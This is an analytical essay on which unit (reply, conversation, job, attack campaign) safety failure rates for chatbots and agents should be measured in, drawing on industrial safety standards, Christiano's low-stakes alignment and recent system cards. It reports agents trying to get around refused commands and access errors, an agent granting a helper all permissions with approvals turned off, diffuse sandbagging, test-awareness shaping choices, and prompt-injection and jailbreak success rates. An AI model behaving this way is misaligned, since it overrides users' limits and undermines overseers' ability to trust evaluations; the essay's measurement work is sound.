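This equation is exact no matter how the failures cluster, because both sides count the same bad replies. The rate must come from the model's own conversations with the people in question, and the equation works only for harm that a judge can attribute to a particular reply. The divisor is usually the hardest number to get, but setting it to 1 gives an upper limit.

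### How a safety standard chooses between demands and hours

Engineers face a similar choice with equipment such as emergency valves. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronic systems, bases this choice on how often the equipment has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) quotes the definitions. In low demand mode, a safety function acts only on demand, and no more than once a year, as with a home smoke alarm. In high demand mode, it also acts only on demand, but more than once a year. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, as with the fly-by-wire control of an aircraft.

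The measure is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand for low demand, and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour for high and continuous demand. The standard divides each scale into four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: chance of failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
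| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

There are two measures because idle equipment can break without anybody noticing. According to an IEC text reproduced in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*, the accident rate in low demand mode is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand, while in the other modes it is the rate of dangerous failures.

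The multiplication stops working when demands are frequent. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives hypothetical failure rates for a sensor, a logic unit and a valve that add up to 4.1 hidden faults per million hours, or 0.036 a year. If staff test the system once a year and repair what they find, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the system is out of order 1.8% of the time. Multiplying this by one demand every two years gives about 0.009 accidents a year. With 20 demands a year, the same multiplication gives 0.36 accidents a year, ten times the number of faults, which is impossible if staff repair the system after every accident. When demands are frequent, one arrives soon after each fault, so the accident rate is about the fault rate, 0.036 a year, and further demands hardly change it.

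The two columns of the table differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). At one demand a year, the two measures therefore put a function at about the same level. An earlier edition came closer to the underlying reason by also requiring demands to come no more than twice as often as tests, as Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High* shows.

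The choice of measure can change how reliable the equipment has to be. In a case study by Lundteigen and colleagues, raising the demand rate from 2 to 20 a year lowers the permitted probability of failure per demand from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, which moves the requirement from level 2 to level 3. The permitted number of failures per hour stays the same.

### What counts as a demand for an AI system?

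For a chatbot, a demand is a conversation that calls for special care, such as one where a user describes a suicide plan or asks how to make a poison. In 2025, OpenAI put the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. At that rate, an average person who used ChatGPT every week would make such a demand about once in 13 years, which is well below IEC's threshold. ChatGPT as a whole gets such demands from about a million people a week.

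IEC's threshold doesn't apply to chatbots, though, because a chatbot doesn't stay broken after a failure the way a stuck valve does. If it has no memory of earlier chats, each conversation starts from the same weights and instructions, so a failure in one doesn't affect the next. The expected number of failures is therefore the number of demands times the failure rate per demand, however often the demands come.

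For an agent, a demand is a point at which it should stop or ask, such as a denied command, a password left in a settings file or a web page with planted instructions. OpenAI measures how often agents fail at some of these points by starting each test run just after the agent has hit a barrier. When a second model had refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. When the barrier was an access error or a similar warning, the rates were 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. These are failure rates per demand. Converting the 19% to a rate per job depends on how often such barriers occur in ordinary jobs. If one job in ten includes one, Astra would fail at such a barrier in 1.9% of jobs.

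But an agent can also do harm when nothing calls for caution, for example by deleting the wrong folder during routine work. In that respect it is more like a fly-by-wire system. A false note in the agent's memory is like a hidden fault, since it can spoil every later decision until somebody finds it. Both are reasons to count failures per unit of work. Hours are a poor measure of work because an agent running on a faster chip takes more actions per hour.

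### When an average rate per decision is enough

Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, defines a situation as low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much. What matters is the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Suppose an agent files a company's invoices, and a clerk needs a minute to fix each misfiled one. Ten mistakes take the same time to fix whether they happen in one afternoon or over a year, so it doesn't matter how they cluster or where one session ends and the next begins. The company needs only a failure rate per decision. Changes in the inputs also matter less. The agent may do badly when a new kind of invoice arrives, but retraining on the new cases fixes this, and the mistakes made before then do little harm.

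Christiano's formal version considers T decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost if the system behaves well afterwards, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before retraining catches up. The goal is a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, on the order of

ρ × k × √T.

The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. Ignoring the constant, the formula with k = 1 allows the equivalent of 100 worst-case mistakes in 10,000 decisions (1%) and 1,000 in a million (0.1%). With k = 1,000, it allows a million in a million decisions, so the guarantee is empty until the system has run for much longer. The guarantee is also empty if one decision can destroy most of what is at stake, because ρ is then too large. In that case the tester needs to know the chance of at least one failure over the whole period, which requires a larger unit.

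The mathematics holds for convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and Christiano argues only informally that neural networks should behave similarly. The argument also assumes an objective that recognises bad decisions, so an average rate gives no protection against failures that no judge can recognise. Christiano warns that a world of low-stakes decisions could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

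Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains a similar division. Anthropic argues separately that its safeguards are likely to mitigate reversible threats and irreversible threats from the internal use of its models. It makes a further claim about diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does deliberately poor work across many tasks. Whether an action is reversible affects the choice of unit. If staff who read the logs a day later can undo the action, a modest rate per action may be acceptable. If they can't, the developer needs a way to block the action beforehand, or evidence that it won't happen even once in the period.

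### What developers report by unit

Recent system cards use several units side by side. The table lists results from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November). The Opus 5 results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, and the Mythos 5.2 results come from quotations in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page.

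| Model | What counts as one unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | One reply in a simulated conversation about mental health | Share of safe replies, higher than for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | One query with a prompt injection | The model resisted 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One injection scenario with 15 attempts | Attackers succeeded in 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The last turn of one coding task | A monitor raised a severe flag on 0.063% |
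| Claude Opus 5 | One browser scenario with a prompt injection | Attackers succeeded in none of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | One injection scenario with 15 attempts | Attackers succeeded in 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | One transcript of an automated audit | Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% |

For the conversations about mental health, OpenAI simulates a whole exchange, has every reply judged, and reports the share of replies that are safe. If 98% of replies were safe in conversations of 20 replies, anywhere from 2% to 40% of the conversations could contain an unsafe one. OpenAI could calculate the exact share of conversations with an unsafe reply from the same transcripts, without simulating or judging anything more.

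The coding result is a rate per final turn, not per task, because it doesn't count problems in earlier turns. OpenAI ran Deployment Simulation on 54,218 past tasks by its own staff, and the new model, Astra, wrote only the last turn of each. Astra received severe flags on 34 of those turns, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks were independent, the 95% upper bound on Astra's rate would be about 1 in 1,200 final turns.

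Reporting by number of attempts is fairly new at OpenAI. Early in 2026, VentureBeat noted that the card for GPT-5.2 didn't show how attack success changed with repeated attempts. The two Astra results on prompt injection, 0.21% and 8.5%, show how much the number of attempts matters. With a 0.21% success rate, the chance of at least one success in fifteen independent tries is 3.1%. That is well short of 8.5%, though part of the gap must come from the different collections of attacks.

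The unit can also change which model looks better. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. A test with no successes may also include few units, such as 129 browser scenarios, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate.

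### A chatbot and people in crisis

Families, doctors and regulators want to know what happens to a person in crisis, so a failure rate per reply isn't the measure they need. A conversation is long enough to show most failures, but people in distress come back, and they can start a new conversation just by closing a window. A better unit is one account over four weeks, starting at the first sign of crisis. Starting there keeps millions of accounts with no sign of crisis out of the denominator. Four weeks is a judgement, and the guarantee has to state the period.

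The unit fails if at least one reply in those weeks encourages self-harm, supplies a method, or ignores an explicit plan and doesn't point to help. For slower harm, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, a judge would have to read all four weeks together, because results for single replies can't be converted into a result for the whole unit.

After release, enough people in crisis use ChatGPT to provide a large sample. Before release, a developer has simulated users and per-turn forecasts like those from Deployment Simulation. Suppose such a forecast is 1 bad reply to a person in crisis per 100,000 turns of all traffic. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If all the bad replies are to such messages, 2% of those messages get one. A person who sends ten of them in four weeks will get 0.2 bad replies on average. If each affected person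 gets two, 10% of these people are affected, and if each gets one, 20% are.

Only the 0.05% in this calculation is a published figure. To convert a real per-turn rate, a developer needs three numbers: the share of turns that come from people in crisis, the number of such turns per person over the four weeks, and the number of bad replies per affected person. The developer could get all three from its logs, estimating the last from milder failures if grave ones are too rare.

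Conversations with people in crisis could count as a low-stakes setting under Christiano's formal definition, because no single conversation matters much to the total value at stake and the developer can retrain. But that definition adds up gains and losses over everybody, and good answers to other people don't make up for a fatal answer to the person in crisis. The average failure rate per reply therefore isn't enough here.

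### A coding agent that runs for days

An engineer deciding whether to give a coding agent a three-day job needs a guarantee that covers the whole episode. Single steps are too small a unit because they depend heavily on each other and a harmful plan may consist of ordinary commands. But it can be unclear where an episode begins and ends, because the software around the model may compress the context, start helper agents, or save notes and restart. Each of these could split one episode into several and lower the failure rate per episode.

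The unit's start and end are harder to move if the person's actions set them. The unit then runs from the person's instruction until they accept the result, and it includes all helper agents and anything the agent leaves running. In one flagged case, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra for an hourly helper to watch and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper all available permissions across its connected systems, turned off the requirement to approve each action, and scheduled it. Such a helper could cause harm weeks after the agent's own run ended.

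A tester could define failure using OpenAI's threshold for severe flags, which is behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. An irreversible action counts as a failure as soon as it happens. It is reasonable to count a reversible one only if it is still uncorrected when the user accepts the result.

Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 three-day jobs fail would take 3,000 jobs without a failure, or 9,000 agent-days. Running copies in parallel takes less time but just as many agent-days, so a developer will probably start from shorter tests. If a three-day job contains as much work as 40 of the turns in OpenAI's simulation, a rate of 0.063% per turn gives 2.5 severe flags per 100 jobs. If each failed job has one flag, 2.5% of jobs fail. If each has five, 0.5% fail.

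That conversion requires the amount of work in a simulated turn and in a real job, the flag rate early and late in a job as well as at the final turn, the number of severe actions per failed job, and the monitor's error rate. It also requires data from jobs like the customer's, since OpenAI cautions that its internal traffic differs from outside use. Always-on agents, such as the "dots" that OpenAI added to the card in late September, have no finished job to count, so their unit has to be a fixed period, with the number of actions stated.

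### A public interface open to attackers

A company that lets outsiders send requests to its model wants to know whether a determined person can get, say, instructions for a weapon. One success is enough for lasting harm, because nobody can take the text back. A rate per request doesn't measure this, and an account is a weak unit because the attacker may open ten. The right unit is a campaign, meaning one attacker's pursuit of one forbidden goal with a stated budget of attempts, time or money, across any number of accounts. The model fails the campaign if any answer gives real help towards the goal.

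OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test comes close to this. With n attempts allowed, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. However, the test covers the model without the filters that OpenAI adds in the live service.

Attack campaigns are hard to sample. Three hundred campaigns without a success would put the failure rate below 1%, but they need skilled attackers, and two teams that start from the same published jailbreak provide little more evidence than one. There is also no natural population of attackers to draw from, so the 1% bound holds only for attackers like those the tester recruited.

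The success rate at a small budget is a poor guide to the rate at a larger one. The 8.5% success rate after 15 attempts would still be 8.5% after 1,000 if the remaining scenarios never work, but 99.7% if every scenario is equally hard and each attempt is independent. An attacker who learns from refusals could do even better. To convert a rate per request into a claim about an attacker's budget, the company needs success rates on the same goals at several budgets, up to the largest one it claims to withstand. It also needs to know which filters were on during those attempts, how many refused requests lead it to suspend an account, what opening another account costs, and how long it takes to block a jailbreak after someone posts it.
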